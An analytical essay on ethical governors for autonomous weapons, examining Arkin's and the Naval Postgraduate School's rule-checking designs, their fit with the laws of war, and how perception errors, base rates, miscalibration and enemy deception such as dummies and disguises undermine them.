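Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School, a U.S. Navy university in California, approached exhaustive testing differently, by testing the orders that specify what a robot should do next.

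In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) wrote the orders for an underwater robot as a finite state machine, a list of stages with fixed rules for moving between them. In their example, the robot first searches area A. If the search succeeds, the robot takes a sample there, and if it fails, the robot goes on to search area B. If the robot gets the sample, it also goes on to area B, but if it doesn't, it returns to base. After searching area B, the robot meets a second vehicle and then returns to base, whether or not the search or the meeting succeeds.

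Every stage ends in success or failure, so these orders allow 18 sequences of results. A person can go through them at a keyboard. The program prints an order such as "Search Area A!", the person types whether the search succeeded, and the program prints the next order. The published log shows three of these sequences. Brutzman and colleagues noted that testing every sequence is possible only if the orders contain no loops and are reasonably simple.

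They then added an ethical check, "Ethical execution possible?", before each task. If the answer is no, the program either skips ahead or aborts the mission. A human, a simulation or the robot's own sensors can supply the answer, as long as it is a definite yes or no.

The exhaustive test is manageable partly because this question is so broad. Arkin's governor breaks the law into separate assertions about the target, the landmarks and the kill zone, and a tester can check how it combines them. In the Navy version, whoever answers the question has to do all that reasoning first. The test therefore shows what the robot will do after each answer, but not how anyone would reach that answer.

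The researchers had learned from experience at sea to prefer simple logic. Brutzman, Blais and Wu (2020) recounted in *Ethical Control of Unmanned Systems* that their first underwater vehicle, Phoenix, used a richer form of logic intended to reproduce a submarine commander's reasoning, but they realised that they could not, in general, prove such a program correct for a given mission. Its successor, Aries, used a finite state machine, and they proved its missions correct "by exhaustion of all possible outcomes". Neither vehicle had ethical constraints. When the researchers started to add them, they introduced a third result for each stage, "exception", so that a robot that stops because of a constraint can act differently from one that has failed.

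By December 2020 the project had a program that could automatically run through the variations of a mission and detect loops, according to the Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*. In *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) described proofs that no possible execution of a mission breaks a constraint. They acknowledged that these proofs assume a robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint.

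The 2013 paper presented the Navy's method as a practical alternative to Arkin's, which it described as relying on forms of artificial intelligence that did not yet exist. This is a reasonable criticism of Arkin's plan as a whole, but less so of the governor's rule interpreter, which is ordinary logic and can be checked just as exhaustively. The Navy group also had an easier setting because, as it pointed out, there are few civilians under water.

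### What the printed algorithms reveal

Reading a program can expose faults that a successful run does not. The points below are inferred from the algorithms and tables that Arkin's group published. The working code may have differed, since both algorithms are outlines that mix English and programming notation.

The most obvious fault is in the last step before an attack. In the 2009 version, once an obligation applies, the main algorithm goes straight from "Optimize proportionality using Principle of Double Intention" to "Engage Target". According to the accompanying text, the governor should suppress the attack if it finds no acceptable weapon and position, and the separate weapon-search algorithm does return "Failure" in that case. But the main algorithm never uses that result, so, taken literally, it would engage the target with no weapon selected.

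The convoy mission could not have revealed this fault because its search succeeded. In the version Arkin and colleagues published in 2012, the drone attacks only "IF proportionality can be achieved" and otherwise continues its mission. This condition repairs the fault and suggests that the group had always intended the restriction. A third mission, with the convoy parked between two hospitals, would have tested whether the working program applied it.

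Both versions also have a less obvious problem with surrender. The algorithm checks whether a target has surrendered or is wounded only after finding that a prohibition applies. If no prohibition refers to surrender, none applies to an enemy soldier who raises his hands in an open field inside the kill zone, so the program moves on to the obligations without checking whether he has surrendered. If he were in a cemetery, the program would make that check, because the rule on cultural property would already have blocked the attack.

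The safety of the soldier in the field depends on a constraint that does not appear in the published examples. The group did not print every constraint, so it may have had one that prohibited attacking people who are hors de combat. If so, the soldier would be safe as long as the program received the right assertion. If not, the branch that tells friendly forces to take prisoners would protect only people whom another rule already protected.

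The weapon search has a smaller fault. It records the position with the lowest predicted carnage, but it then compares the limit with "Carnage", which by that point holds the figure for the last position calculated. The program can therefore reject a weapon that has an acceptable position if the last position it examined was over the limit. It can't approve an unacceptable position this way, because if the last figure is within the limit, the lowest must be too.

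### The bomb or the missiles

The order in which the program considers weapons has larger consequences. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and compares all of that weapon's release positions. If the damage from the least harmful position is tolerable, it stops searching. In the convoy mission, the GBU-12 met this condition, so the program never evaluated the Hellfires.

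The bomb had a 90% chance of neutralising the convoy, and each Hellfire missile had a 20% chance. The drone carried four Hellfires, so if their chances were independent, the probability that at least one would succeed was 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. The bomb's radius for civilian casualties was 2,000 feet, compared with 20 feet for a missile, so the area within it was 10,000 times as large.

By the group's figures, a Hellfire had to land within 10 feet of a vehicle to disable it and could injure civilians within 20 feet of the explosion. People in a taxi more than 30 feet from the nearest convoy vehicle would therefore be outside the danger area of any missile that landed close enough to disable a vehicle. The group's account gives no distances for the taxi or the buildings.

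Moving the bomb's release position could not have helped anyone close to the convoy. For the bomb to disable the convoy, it had to land within 1,000 feet of it. If someone was standing in the open within 1,000 feet of the convoy, then (treating the convoy as a single point):

distance from person to impact ≤ 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 feet

So that person was inside the civilian casualty radius wherever the bomb landed, which may explain why the program found no position that eliminated the danger to civilians. The choice of position could affect only people between 1,000 and 3,000 feet away, and anyone farther off was safe regardless.

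The choice of weapon affects people near the target much more than the choice of position does, and the program gives priority to the weapon's effectiveness. The group wrote that the search maximises the chance of success while minimising collateral damage. These aims conflict in the convoy mission, and the algorithm considers less destructive weapons only if the most effective one would do too much harm.

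Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires more than this. Its duty to take feasible precautions in choosing weapons is separate from proportionality, so an attack that causes an acceptable amount of harm can still be unlawful if the attacker could feasibly have achieved the same result with less harm. The program limits the harm from the first acceptable weapon and chooses the release position that minimises it, but does not check whether another weapon would cause less.

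A commander could defend choosing the bomb. The missiles have a 59% chance of success, compared with 90% for the bomb, and using them would leave the drone with none for later targets. Their chances of hitting might not be independent either, since the convoy would probably scatter after the first explosion, and some vehicles might drive towards the apartment building. Any that escaped could go on to kill soldiers or civilians elsewhere. Military considerations count when deciding which precautions are feasible, so the law does not require an attacker to choose the least harmful weapon regardless of whether it works.

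This strong reply might well justify the bomb with better figures, but it depends on a comparison that the program never made. Once the bomb's damage counted as "low", the taxi's occupants, the unused missiles and the difference between 59% and 90% had no influence on the choice.

The group could have programmed the comparison. A commander might set a minimum chance of success, q, and the estimator would find the least harmful option that met it. Four Hellfires would qualify with q at 50% but fall just short at 60%, so the drone would then use the bomb. A person would still have to decide how much extra chance of success is worth harming a taxi full of people, but setting q would make that decision visible before the mission.

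### The encoded rules and the treaties

Even a complete check of G(a) against R(a) would not show whether R matches the law. Readers can compare two of the prohibitions that the group printed in full with the treaties.

The description of the hospital rule is almost a copy of Article 18 of the Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which says that civilian hospitals "may in no circumstances" be the object of attack and that the parties must respect and protect them at all times. The group did not include Article 19, under which a hospital can lose this protection if someone uses it, outside its humanitarian role, to commit acts harmful to the enemy. Even then, the attacker must first give a warning, with a reasonable time limit in all appropriate cases, and may act only if the warning is ignored. Treating wounded soldiers and storing the small arms taken from them do not count as harmful acts.

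Leaving out Article 19 makes the governor stricter than the law. It would block the bombing of a hospital that enemy troops were using as a firing position, even after a warning. An army may choose to accept that restriction, and doing so has a practical advantage, since encoding the exception would require more assertions about who was shooting from where and whether anyone had heeded the warning. But the group's constraint presents the stricter rule as the law itself.

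The prototype also uses a broad definition of "attack". Its governor rejects every position from which the bomb's structural damage circle would cover the hospital. Article 18 forbids making a hospital the object of attack, but a pilot who bombs a nearby convoy is not aiming at the hospital. Any damage to the hospital would raise questions of precaution, proportionality and the duty to protect it.

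It is not clear how the program applied the hospital rule, because the group printed only a description of it. The group gave "target is in proximity to a medical facility" as an example of an assertion the evidence generator could produce, and described the hospital as "in close proximity" to the convoy. Yet it reported that no prohibition applied when the governor first checked, whereas the cemetery rule blocked the attack because of the target's proximity alone. The hospital rule may have used a different formula or a shorter distance.

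The rule on cultural property departs further from its sources. Its description prohibits attacks on cultural property, including "buildings dedicated to religion, art, science, charitable purposes, and historic monuments". The list closely follows one in Article 27 of the Hague Regulations of 1907, a treaty on land warfare. But Article 27 requires attackers to spare such buildings only "as far as possible", and only if nobody is using them for military purposes. The prototype's rule has neither qualification. The Hague Convention of 1954, which deals with cultural property, also allows an exception where military necessity "imperatively requires" one. The prototype has a score for military necessity, but uses it only to limit collateral damage.

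An ordinary cemetery probably does not qualify as cultural property. The 1954 convention covers property "of great importance to the cultural heritage of every people", and Article 53 of Additional Protocol I protects historic monuments, works of art and places of worship that form part of a people's cultural or spiritual heritage. An ancient burial ground or a famous shrine might meet these definitions, but a village graveyard normally would not. It isn't a building dedicated to religion either. Other treaty rules require respect for the graves of the war dead, and a cemetery is normally a civilian object that nobody may target directly. These rules don't automatically protect enemy soldiers standing in a cemetery.

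Under the laws of war, a commander deciding whether to attack the funeral would therefore have to consider civilian mourners, damage to the site and the other precautions in Article 57. The commander might still hold fire, but the simulated drone did so without assessing any of these factors. The American officers in 2006 described the restriction as a rule of engagement, which fits the treaties better.

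The formula for cultural property also differs from the treaties in that it tests how close the target is to the landmark. The treaties protect the landmark, and the danger to it comes from the explosion. Under the formula, a tank parked beside a museum would be immune even from a weapon too small to damage the building, while a museum farther away could go unprotected. Suppose the program counts anything within 300 feet as nearby, a figure invented for this example, and the museum is 400 feet from the tank. The prohibition would be false at every release position, because the formula contains nothing about the bomb. The GBU-12's damage circle of 500 feet could then cover the museum, and only the general limit on collateral damage could prevent the strike.

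## What happens to the same rules when perception is wrong?

The cemetery rule stopped the attack on the funeral because both of its assertions were true. The drone had identified the soldiers, and the cemetery was on its map. Arkin's group printed the rule in full, so anyone can change those inputs and work out on paper what the governor would do if the drone misread the scene.

### Errors that stop an attack and errors that permit one

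Let D stand for "TargetDiscriminated" and L for "TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". The prohibition is D AND L. The governor also refuses to attack anything that the drone has not discriminated. Leaving the other rules aside, it therefore permits an attack only if:

D AND NOT (D AND L)

This simplifies to D AND NOT L, so the target must count as an identified enemy and must not count as near a landmark.

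If the drone fails to identify the soldiers at the funeral, D is false. The prohibition is then false too, because it requires both assertions to be true, but the separate check on discrimination still stops the attack.

The result is different if the cemetery is missing from the map and the drone's sensors don't detect it, because the evidence generator never posts L. The group did not explain how the interpreter treats a missing assertion, but it probably counts as false, since the printed algorithm has no branch for "unknown". If so, D AND L is false, the prohibition doesn't apply, and the governor moves on to the obligations. If one of them orders attacks on musters and the weapon search succeeds, the drone bombs the funeral. It would report no broken constraint, because its records would not include L.

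In computer science, the closed-world assumption means that anything not recorded as true counts as false. This works well for a railway timetable, since a train that isn't listed probably doesn't run, but badly for a map of a war zone, which may leave out a village graveyard.

The same reasoning gives the effect of other mistakes. In each row below, the rest of the governor's inputs would allow an attack.

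| What is really there | What the drone's data show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers | Nobody identified as an enemy | No attack |
| Civilians | Enemy soldiers | Attack permitted |
| A cemetery beside the target | Open ground | Attack permitted |
| Open ground beside the target | A cemetery | No attack |
| A soldier surrendering | A soldier standing still | Attack permitted, even if the governor has a rule on surrender |
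| An occupied taxi | An empty road | The harm estimate is too low, so the governor may permit an attack it should have blocked |

The governor permits the drone to fire only if certain facts are established, such as the target's identity. If the drone fails to detect one of these, it holds fire. Other facts, such as a nearby landmark or a surrender, prohibit firing, so the drone may attack if it misses one. False detections have the opposite effect: a mistaken identification may lead to an attack, while a landmark or surrender that isn't there makes the drone hold fire. All of these errors can be accidental, but an enemy could also cause them deliberately.

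How a programmer writes a rule can change which errors are dangerous. One of the group's rules forbids attacks outside the mission boundaries, but the group published only a description of it, not the formula. If the rule forbids attack when "NOT TargetWithinKillzone" is true, a drone that has lost track of the target's position will hold fire. If the condition is "TargetOutsideKillzone", the same drone may shoot. The two versions mean the same thing in English and have the same result whenever the position is known, so readers cannot tell from the published missions which one the group used.

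A programmer could make the cemetery rule safer by adding a third value, "unknown", and blocking the attack whenever L has that value. This would resemble the treaty rule that a person must be considered a civilian in case of doubt. But it would also prevent the drone from attacking in most of a war zone, because few places have been searched for every graveyard and shrine. A commander would probably let the governor treat a recently surveyed area as clear, but the survey could be wrong.

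The governor's error rate also depends on how the inputs combine. Let r be the chance that the drone identifies enemy soldiers, and s the chance that it recognises a cemetery. If the two are independent, the chance that it wrongly clears an attack on enemy soldiers at a funeral is r × (1 − s). With r at 50% and s at 90%, this is 5%. If engineers improve r to 95% and leave s alone, it rises to 9.5%, because the drone finds more enemies to attack. A good score for target recognition is therefore a poor guide to how often the whole system will break the rule.

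### When most people are civilians

Mistaking civilians for enemies is the most serious error in the table, and its frequency depends heavily on how many civilians are present.

A hypothetical drone watches 1,000 people, 50 of whom are combatants. Its software flags 90% of the combatants and 5% of the 950 civilians as combatants. It therefore flags 45 combatants and about 48 civilians, and misses five combatants. The software has classified almost 95% of the people correctly, but slightly more than half of those it flagged are civilians.

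The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule for working out how likely something is after new evidence. If b is the proportion of combatants (the base rate), r the share of combatants flagged and f the share of civilians flagged, then:

proportion of flags that are correct = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

The next table keeps r at 90% and f at 5%, and changes only the number of combatants.

| Combatants among 1,000 people | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Proportion correct |
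|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 25 | 95% |
| 50 | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 49.75 | 8% |

A much larger share of the same software's flags would be correct on a front line than in a market town, where most people are civilians. With 50 combatants and 950 civilians present, the software could wrongly flag only about five civilians if nine out of ten flags were to be correct, a rate of 0.5% instead of 5%.

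The governor cannot correct a mistaken identification. Each flag reaches the blackboard as "Target Is Discriminated", and the remaining rules deal with where the target is, what is nearby and what the mission requires. If the software mistakes a civilian for a soldier, the civilian passes these checks as easily as a soldier would.

Commanders can improve the base rate by drawing kill zones in places that civilians have left. In the extreme case, everyone in the zone is a combatant and the software can't wrongly flag a civilian. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea comes close to this. *How Does a Terminator Know When to Not Terminate?* (Anderson, 2010) quotes the cognitive scientist Colin Allen, who said that everybody knows to keep out, but that the automatic guns there could not tell a child who wandered in from an adult. Such a gun could have a nearly perfect record and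 still fail to protect a civilian who entered the zone.

### Is 90% certainty right nine times out of ten?

The governor is designed to block an attack when the drone's certainty about its target, λ, is below the threshold τ. This protects civilians only if the certainties are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 90% of targets reported with a certainty of 0.9 are enemies.

Calibration can fail even when the software recognises people just as well as it did in testing. Suppose engineers tested the software above on equal numbers of combatants and civilians. About 95% of its flags were correct, so they programmed it to report each flag with a certainty of 0.95. The commander sets τ at 0.9. In a town where 50 people in 1,000 are combatants, only 49% of the flags are correct, but the software still reports 0.95 for each. All 93 or so flagged people therefore clear the threshold, including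 the 48 civilians.

Raising the threshold τ to 0.96 would protect the civilians only by blocking every attack. To correct the certainties, the engineers would have to calculate them using the proportion of combatants in the town instead of the proportion in their test. The software would then report 0.49 for each flag, and the governor would not fire. But someone would first have to know roughly how many combatants were in the town, and nobody knows that in an insurgency.

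Recognition may also get worse in a new place. The software may have learned to recognize rifles in clear desert weather and then have to work in rain, among farmers who carry long-handled tools. If it now flags only 70% of combatants and also flags 10% of civilians, it will make 35 correct flags and 95 wrong ones in the town, which means only 27% are correct. Unless someone recalibrates it, it may still report a confidence of 0.95.

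A single accuracy figure therefore can't justify a threshold. Engineers would need separate figures for missed combatants and wrongly flagged civilians at each altitude and in each kind of weather and place, and would have to compare the reported certainties with the results. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that laboratory conditions alone can't establish such a weapon's reliability, which also depends on who uses it and in what context. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology who wants a treaty on such weapons, told Anderson that the world needed standards and a test to prove that the technology "can truly discriminate".

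### What a camera can show from the air

Altitude strongly affects how much detail a drone's camera can capture. If the picture is 1,920 pixels wide and covers a strip of ground 200 metres across, each pixel covers about 10 centimetres. Seen from directly above, a person's shoulders are about five pixels wide. A rifle one metre long and five centimetres thick is about ten pixels long and half a pixel thick, and a hoe would look much the same. If the drone doubles its height without changing the lens, the shoulders shrink to two or three pixels.

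If the operator zooms in until the picture covers only 40 metres, the rifle is nearly 50 pixels long and its shape may become clear. But a cemetery 100 metres away is then outside the picture. In the governor's terms, zooming in makes mistakes about D less likely and mistakes about L more likely. The map can make up for this if the cemetery is marked on it.

Drone crews already faced this problem. Anderson reported in 2010 that a drone's camera showed such a small area that its pilot had to compare the view with separate satellite pictures to understand the scene. The U.S. Air Force was about to introduce Gorgon Stare, which combined five high-resolution cameras and four night-vision cameras to watch an area the size of a small town. The wider view would make it easier to notice a graveyard near a target. It would also produce far more video than people could watch, so the designers expected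 software to choose which movements to show them. A mistake in that selection could keep a scene from reaching an analyst.

### Recognising a person and judging his status

Even perfect pictures would not supply every assertion the governor needs. A camera can show that a person is holding a rifle, but whether the law allows an attack on that person depends on facts that may not be visible.

The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, circles over an area, detects radar signals and dives on any radar that its database does not list as friendly. *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (Sharkey, 2012) points out that the Harpy can't distinguish a radar at an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school. It can identify the radar correctly and still attack unlawfully, because it has no information about the building underneath.

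People are harder to judge than radars. *Targeting People* (2019), a paper by the British weapons-control group Article 36, says that a sensor can only match "proxy indicators" such as contours, features and gestures. But the legal test is whether someone belongs to a state's armed forces, has a continuous combat role in an armed group, or is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Such civilians lose their protection only while they take part. A farmer who lays a mine at night may be a lawful target while he does it and a protected civilian when he harvests his wheat the next morning, though his face and clothes may be the same.

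States and lawyers also disagree about what counts as taking a direct part in hostilities, which makes it hard even to measure how well software recognises it. To calculate an error rate, a tester needs pictures with correct labels, and two competent lawyers might label the same picture differently.

Surrender and wounds raise similar difficulties. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes a hypothetical robot sentry that has shot an intruder once and now detects him lying on the ground. He may have been knocked over by the blast, be pretending to be hurt, have a slight wound that would let somebody capture him quickly, or have a serious wound that has put him out of the fight. These possibilities can look alike from a distance, but the rule on people who are hors de combat clearly protects him only in the last. An assertion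 such as "target is lying down" may therefore be true without settling whether the rule protects him.

Sharkey argued that robots lacked three things they would need to comply with the principle of distinction.

- Adequate sensing. Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors might detect a human being, he wrote, but could not tell much else about the person.
- A definition that a programmer could use. Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant.
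- Common sense and awareness of the battlefield. Sharkey suspected that no computer could practically match people at this.

Sharkey's argument about definitions is weaker against the governor than it first appears, because the governor requires positive evidence that a target is an enemy. Anyone who does not fit the definition of an enemy is safe by default, even if the governor cannot recognise them as a civilian. This works well for tanks and uniformed soldiers. Against insurgents in ordinary clothes, the programmer still needs a usable definition of direct participation in hostilities, so Sharkey's objection still applies. The governor also has to count civilians when it estimates collateral damage, and there the default is dangerous because it leaves out anyone the drone has failed to detect.

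Sharkey made his claims about sensing and common sense in 2012, and he allowed that an unexpected advance might change his mind. Image recognition has improved greatly since then, and some AI systems can now describe what the people in a photograph seem to be doing, so his doubts are a poor guide to what current software can recognise. But plausible descriptions of photographs do not show how often a system would misclassify people seen from a drone, and the base-rate problem requires that error rate to be very low.

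Sharkey also criticized the governor itself, calling it a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems that nobody had yet developed. He said it could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair and a tank" apart. He was right, and the group itself said it had assumed accurate discrimination. He overstated his case by writing that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype included a logic interpreter that drew conclusions from its assertions. But the interpreter could not check whether an assertion was true, as his example requires.

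The philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello made a different objection, which Human Rights Watch quoted. They wrote that when civilians are present, identifying combatants "frequently requires the attribution of intention". They added that a system without emotions could not use its own emotional states to predict what others would feel or do. Human Rights Watch gave the example of a frightened mother who runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise her fear and the children's game, but a robot might register one person running at it and two people with weapons.

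The part about intention is convincing. In the example, "person is running towards the robot" is true, and what matters is why she is running. The part about emotion proves less. It rules out one way of understanding people, imagining what one would feel in their place. An observer can also learn from experience how people usually behave, without sharing their feelings. An American crew flying a drone over Afghanistan avoided a terrible mistake this way.

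### Four men on a hilltop

In August 2007 a pilot at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada was flying an armed Reaper drone over eastern Afghanistan. As Anderson told the story, the pilot saw four men on a hilltop at 2 a.m. local time. They were in a perfect position to ambush an American raiding party that was due in a few hours, and nobody had reported any coalition soldiers on the hill. The crew agreed that the men were insurgents. Their commander, Colonel David Sullivan, ordered the attack, and the pilot began the ten-minute sequence for launching a Hellfire missile.

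Sullivan then noticed that two of the men were doing sit-ups and push-ups. He had watched small groups of Taliban for years, and he later said that "they would not be doing exercises". Commanders on the ground asked their units to check once more. On the infrared video, Sullivan saw one of the figures pick up a portable phone. The men were American soldiers, and he stopped the strike with minutes to spare.

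If the crew's first conclusion had gone to the governor as an assertion, "Target Is Discriminated" would have been set to true. If the hill was also in a kill zone, had no landmark or civilians nearby, and the mission required attacks on groups of enemy soldiers, nothing in the published rules would have stopped the missile, because none of them covers exercise. A programmer could easily add a rule about push-ups today, but to prevent the strike, someone would have had to think of it before that night.

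Although the push-ups did not prove that the men were American, they gave Sullivan a reason to doubt what everyone in the room had treated as settled, and to ask the people who could find out. The governor has no equivalent step. It recomputes its assertions each time the controller proposes an attack, so new evidence could change them, but only if the perception software uses push-ups as evidence of identity. A low λ could also make the drone look again, but λ might not have been low here, since the crew had been certain enough to start the countdown.

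The crew had also treated missing information as a "no", as the governor did with the missing cemetery. They had no report of friendly soldiers on the hill, took this as evidence that there were none, and came within minutes of killing their own troops.

This was a near miss involving friendly forces, so it doesn't directly show how well a crew can recognise civilians. It is also a single story, told by the man who stopped the strike. Similar crews may have missed similar clues, and those cases would be less likely to appear in a magazine. The story does show that behaviour nobody had listed in advance can be useful evidence of identity.

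### More sensors and better networks

Arkin's essay *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* lists better software for distinguishing combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems" that remained. But he expected robots to make this distinction better than people eventually. They could carry sensors that soldiers lack, such as radar that works through walls and instruments that detect vibrations in the ground. They could combine data from many distant sensors and human sources faster than a person could. And because a robot need not protect itself, it could hold back when it was unsure of a target. He repeated these arguments in the 2017 UNODA paper.

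An extra sensor can help a lot. Suppose the drone in the town with 50 combatants among 1,000 people needs a second sensor to confirm each flag, and that this sensor also flags 90% of combatants and 5% of civilians. If the two sensors make their mistakes independently, about 41 of the 45 flagged combatants remain flagged, but only two or three of the 48 flagged civilians do. The proportion of flags that are correct rises from 49% to about 94%.

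That improvement depends on the mistakes being independent. A second camera, or a second look from the same camera, will probably make the same error about a farmer's hoe. A different kind of sensor, such as a metal detector, might correct an error about a wooden pole but not one about a steel tool. Extra sensors also help less with questions about legal status than with questions about objects. If both sensors correctly show that a man is carrying a rifle, neither has shown whether he is an insurgent, a policeman or a shepherd guarding his flock.

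Networks could supply some facts that a camera can't. If every American unit had automatically sent its position to the Reaper, software could have ruled out the strike on the hilltop without having to interpret the push-ups. This strongly supports Arkin, because the crew lacked information that somebody on their own side had. But farmers, mourners and taxi drivers don't report their positions to an army, so the network would protect them much less well than it would protect American soldiers.

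Arkin's argument that robots can risk waiting also has force. A soldier who fears for his life may shoot at a doubtful figure, while a robot could move closer and risk destruction. This would reduce errors in cases the robot recognises as doubtful. In the examples with the missing cemetery and the uncalibrated certainties, however, the robot registers no doubt. The map shows open ground and the software reports a certainty of 0.95, so even a robot designed to hold fire whenever it is unsure would attack.

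## What could an enemy do who knows the rules?

Nobody in the published missions reacts to the drone. The soldiers go on with their funeral, the convoy does nothing to avoid attack, and none of them has studied what the governor will permit. A real enemy would learn from each strike, and from each time a drone circled and left without firing, and would use that knowledge to plan for the next encounter.

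### Average errors and chosen errors

Suppose a recognition system almost always fails when a low sun casts long shadows across the target, and never fails otherwise. When missions take place at random times, it fails in one scene out of 1,000. If the enemy notices the pattern and moves only at dusk, the same system fails nearly every time.

An ordinary test estimates a system's average failure rate, weighting each scene by how often it comes up by chance. An enemy will look for the scene, among those they can choose, where the system is most likely to fail. A system with an average failure rate of 0.1% can still fail every time in that scene.

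The enemy can find such a scene by trial and error, without understanding the software. If each new trick has a 1% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tricks works is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. That is 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300, and the enemy can then repeat the trick that worked. But failed tries may get people killed, and the enemy must be able to tell which ones worked.

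*A perspective on civilian-to-defence research transfer to SDD* (2026), a white paper on military software, concludes that validation under normal conditions provides "no evidence" of how a model behaves once an adversary is present. This is a little too strong, since a system that fails in normal conditions will probably fail under attack too. But the claim holds for systems that pass, because no enemy chose the scenes they were tested on. The white paper recommends programs that search automatically for failing scenarios, but it lists jamming and false sensor signals as next steps.

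### Ruses and perfidy

The laws of war permit a great deal of deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I allows ruses, which mislead an enemy without abusing the protections of the law. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that the law protects him, or requires him to protect someone else, while intending to betray that belief.

| What a force does | How the Protocol treats it |
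|---|---|
| Camouflages a tank or sets out a dummy one | Permitted ruse, Article 37(2) |
| Sends false messages about where its troops are | Permitted ruse, Article 37(2) |
| Pretends to surrender, then shoots the soldiers who come to take prisoners | Perfidy, Article 37(1) |
| Hides rifles under farmers' clothes to get close to a patrol and kill it | Perfidy, Article 37(1) |
| Paints a red cross on an ammunition truck | Improper use of an emblem, Article 38, even if nobody is hurt |
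| Uses the residents of an apartment building to deter an attack on its tanks | Unlawful shielding, Article 51(7) |

As Price (2020) pointed out in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, the treaty outlaws perfidy only when it leads to one of the listed harms. Damage to property does not count, according to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, an online guide to international law. According to the same guide, the United States holds that the customary rule doesn't cover capture, while the ICRC holds that it does.

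Article 37 leaves a gap when the victim of the deception is a machine. Suppose a soldier raises his hands, the drone's governor blocks the attack, and he then picks up a launcher and shoots the drone down. He has feigned surrender, but he has only destroyed property. If he instead kills a member of an enemy patrol, lawyers could still ask whether a drone can have the "confidence" that Article 37 mentions. *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems* (Velenczei, 2025) examines whether AI systems can form the beliefs and trust that the definition requires.

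A year later White, Kwik and Velenczei (2026), in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict*, argued for a functional test of whether a signal led the target, human or machine, to act as the duty to honour a protection requires. They reasoned that the ban on perfidy exists to keep signals such as a white flag reliable, not to protect anyone's feelings of trust. This is convincing, because if drone operators respond to fake surrenders by demanding stronger proof, some soldiers who really want to give up will die.

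### The cemetery as a refuge

An enemy can benefit from the cemetery rule without deceiving the drone. The governor permits an attack only if the target is an identified enemy and is not near a cultural landmark. A commander who knows this can hold meetings in a cemetery and park trucks beside a shrine. Even when the drone identifies the men correctly and its map is accurate, the governor blocks every attack, as its designers intended.

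How much ground the rule shelters depends on how close to a landmark counts as nearby. If the limit were 300 feet, an invented figure, each landmark would protect about 6.5 acres. Twenty shrines, graveyards and museums whose circles don't overlap would shelter about 130 acres, a fifth of a town one mile square. The enemy could use this ground for months, because the prohibition applies no matter how important the target is.

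An enemy could have learned from the news in September 2006 that American rules of engagement in Afghanistan protected cemeteries. But commanders could waive those rules, so he could not be sure that a cemetery was safe. The prototype's rule is fixed, so he could rely on it unless two people used the override.

A programmer might try to remove the refuge by adding an exception for sites that the enemy uses for military purposes. The governor would then need an assertion that a site is being used this way, and an enemy could manipulate that assertion too. He might fire a mortar from a cemetery an hour before a real funeral, hoping that the drone would bomb the mourners and that the world would blame the drone's owners.

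An attacker also has good reasons to keep holding fire after the enemy has learned the rule. If fighters bring their families to the funeral to deter an attack, they violate Article 51(7). But under Article 51(8), this violation does not release the attacker from his duties towards civilians. He must still count the families when assessing proportionality and take precautions to spare them.

If only fighters are present, the law might permit an attack on an ordinary graveyard, and the commander would decide whether to order one. The drone could instead follow the men after the funeral until they reach an empty road. Some may escape in the meantime, but the commander may accept that to avoid desecrating graves, angering the local population, or killing a civilian the camera missed. If the men are firing from the cemetery, however, waiting would expose his own troops.

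An enemy who uses a correct rule to protect himself mainly deprives the attacker of a military opportunity, but if he corrupts the information that reaches the governor, he may cause harm to civilians.

### Disguises, dummies and altered objects

An enemy can use disguises and dummies to control whether the assertion that the drone has discriminated its target is true. If a soldier is disguised, the assertion is false and the drone holds fire. With a dummy, the drone mistakes a piece of wood or an inflatable shell for a real target, which makes the assertion true.

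The drone in the published missions carried six weapons, so a few convincing dummies could leave it unarmed. Dummies could also endanger civilians. If the convoy near the hospital were made up of dummy trucks, attacking it would bring no military advantage, but the governor's blackboard would still list a convoy and an obligation to attack it. The weapon search would produce the same result as before, and the governor would allow the attack, counting the danger to the people in the taxi as low collateral damage. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have used dummy weapons to draw fire, sometimes from crews watching through a drone's camera.

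A US test shows how little technology a disguise may need. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had developed a system for detecting people who approached a squad. The defence analyst Paul Scharre described the test in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) retold it. For six days, Marines walked around in front of the system to provide training data. On the seventh, eight of them tried to reach and touch the robot undetected.

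All eight Marines evaded the system. It had learned to recognise people walking, so they moved in other ways. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. Phil Root, a DARPA official, recalled hearing the pair under the box giggling the whole way.

This was a single informal test of an early system, and Scharre said that it didn't indicate what AI could do in 2023. It is more useful for showing how the errors a system makes on average differ from those an enemy deliberately causes. The detector might have scored excellently in a test on another six days of ordinary walking.

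Scharre similarly concluded that the armed forces operate in an "inherently adversarial environment" where people can always adapt. All the Marines' tricks kept the system from detecting them. An armed drone with the governor's rules would have held its fire on the Marines if fooled in the same way, but it could also miss civilians when estimating collateral damage.

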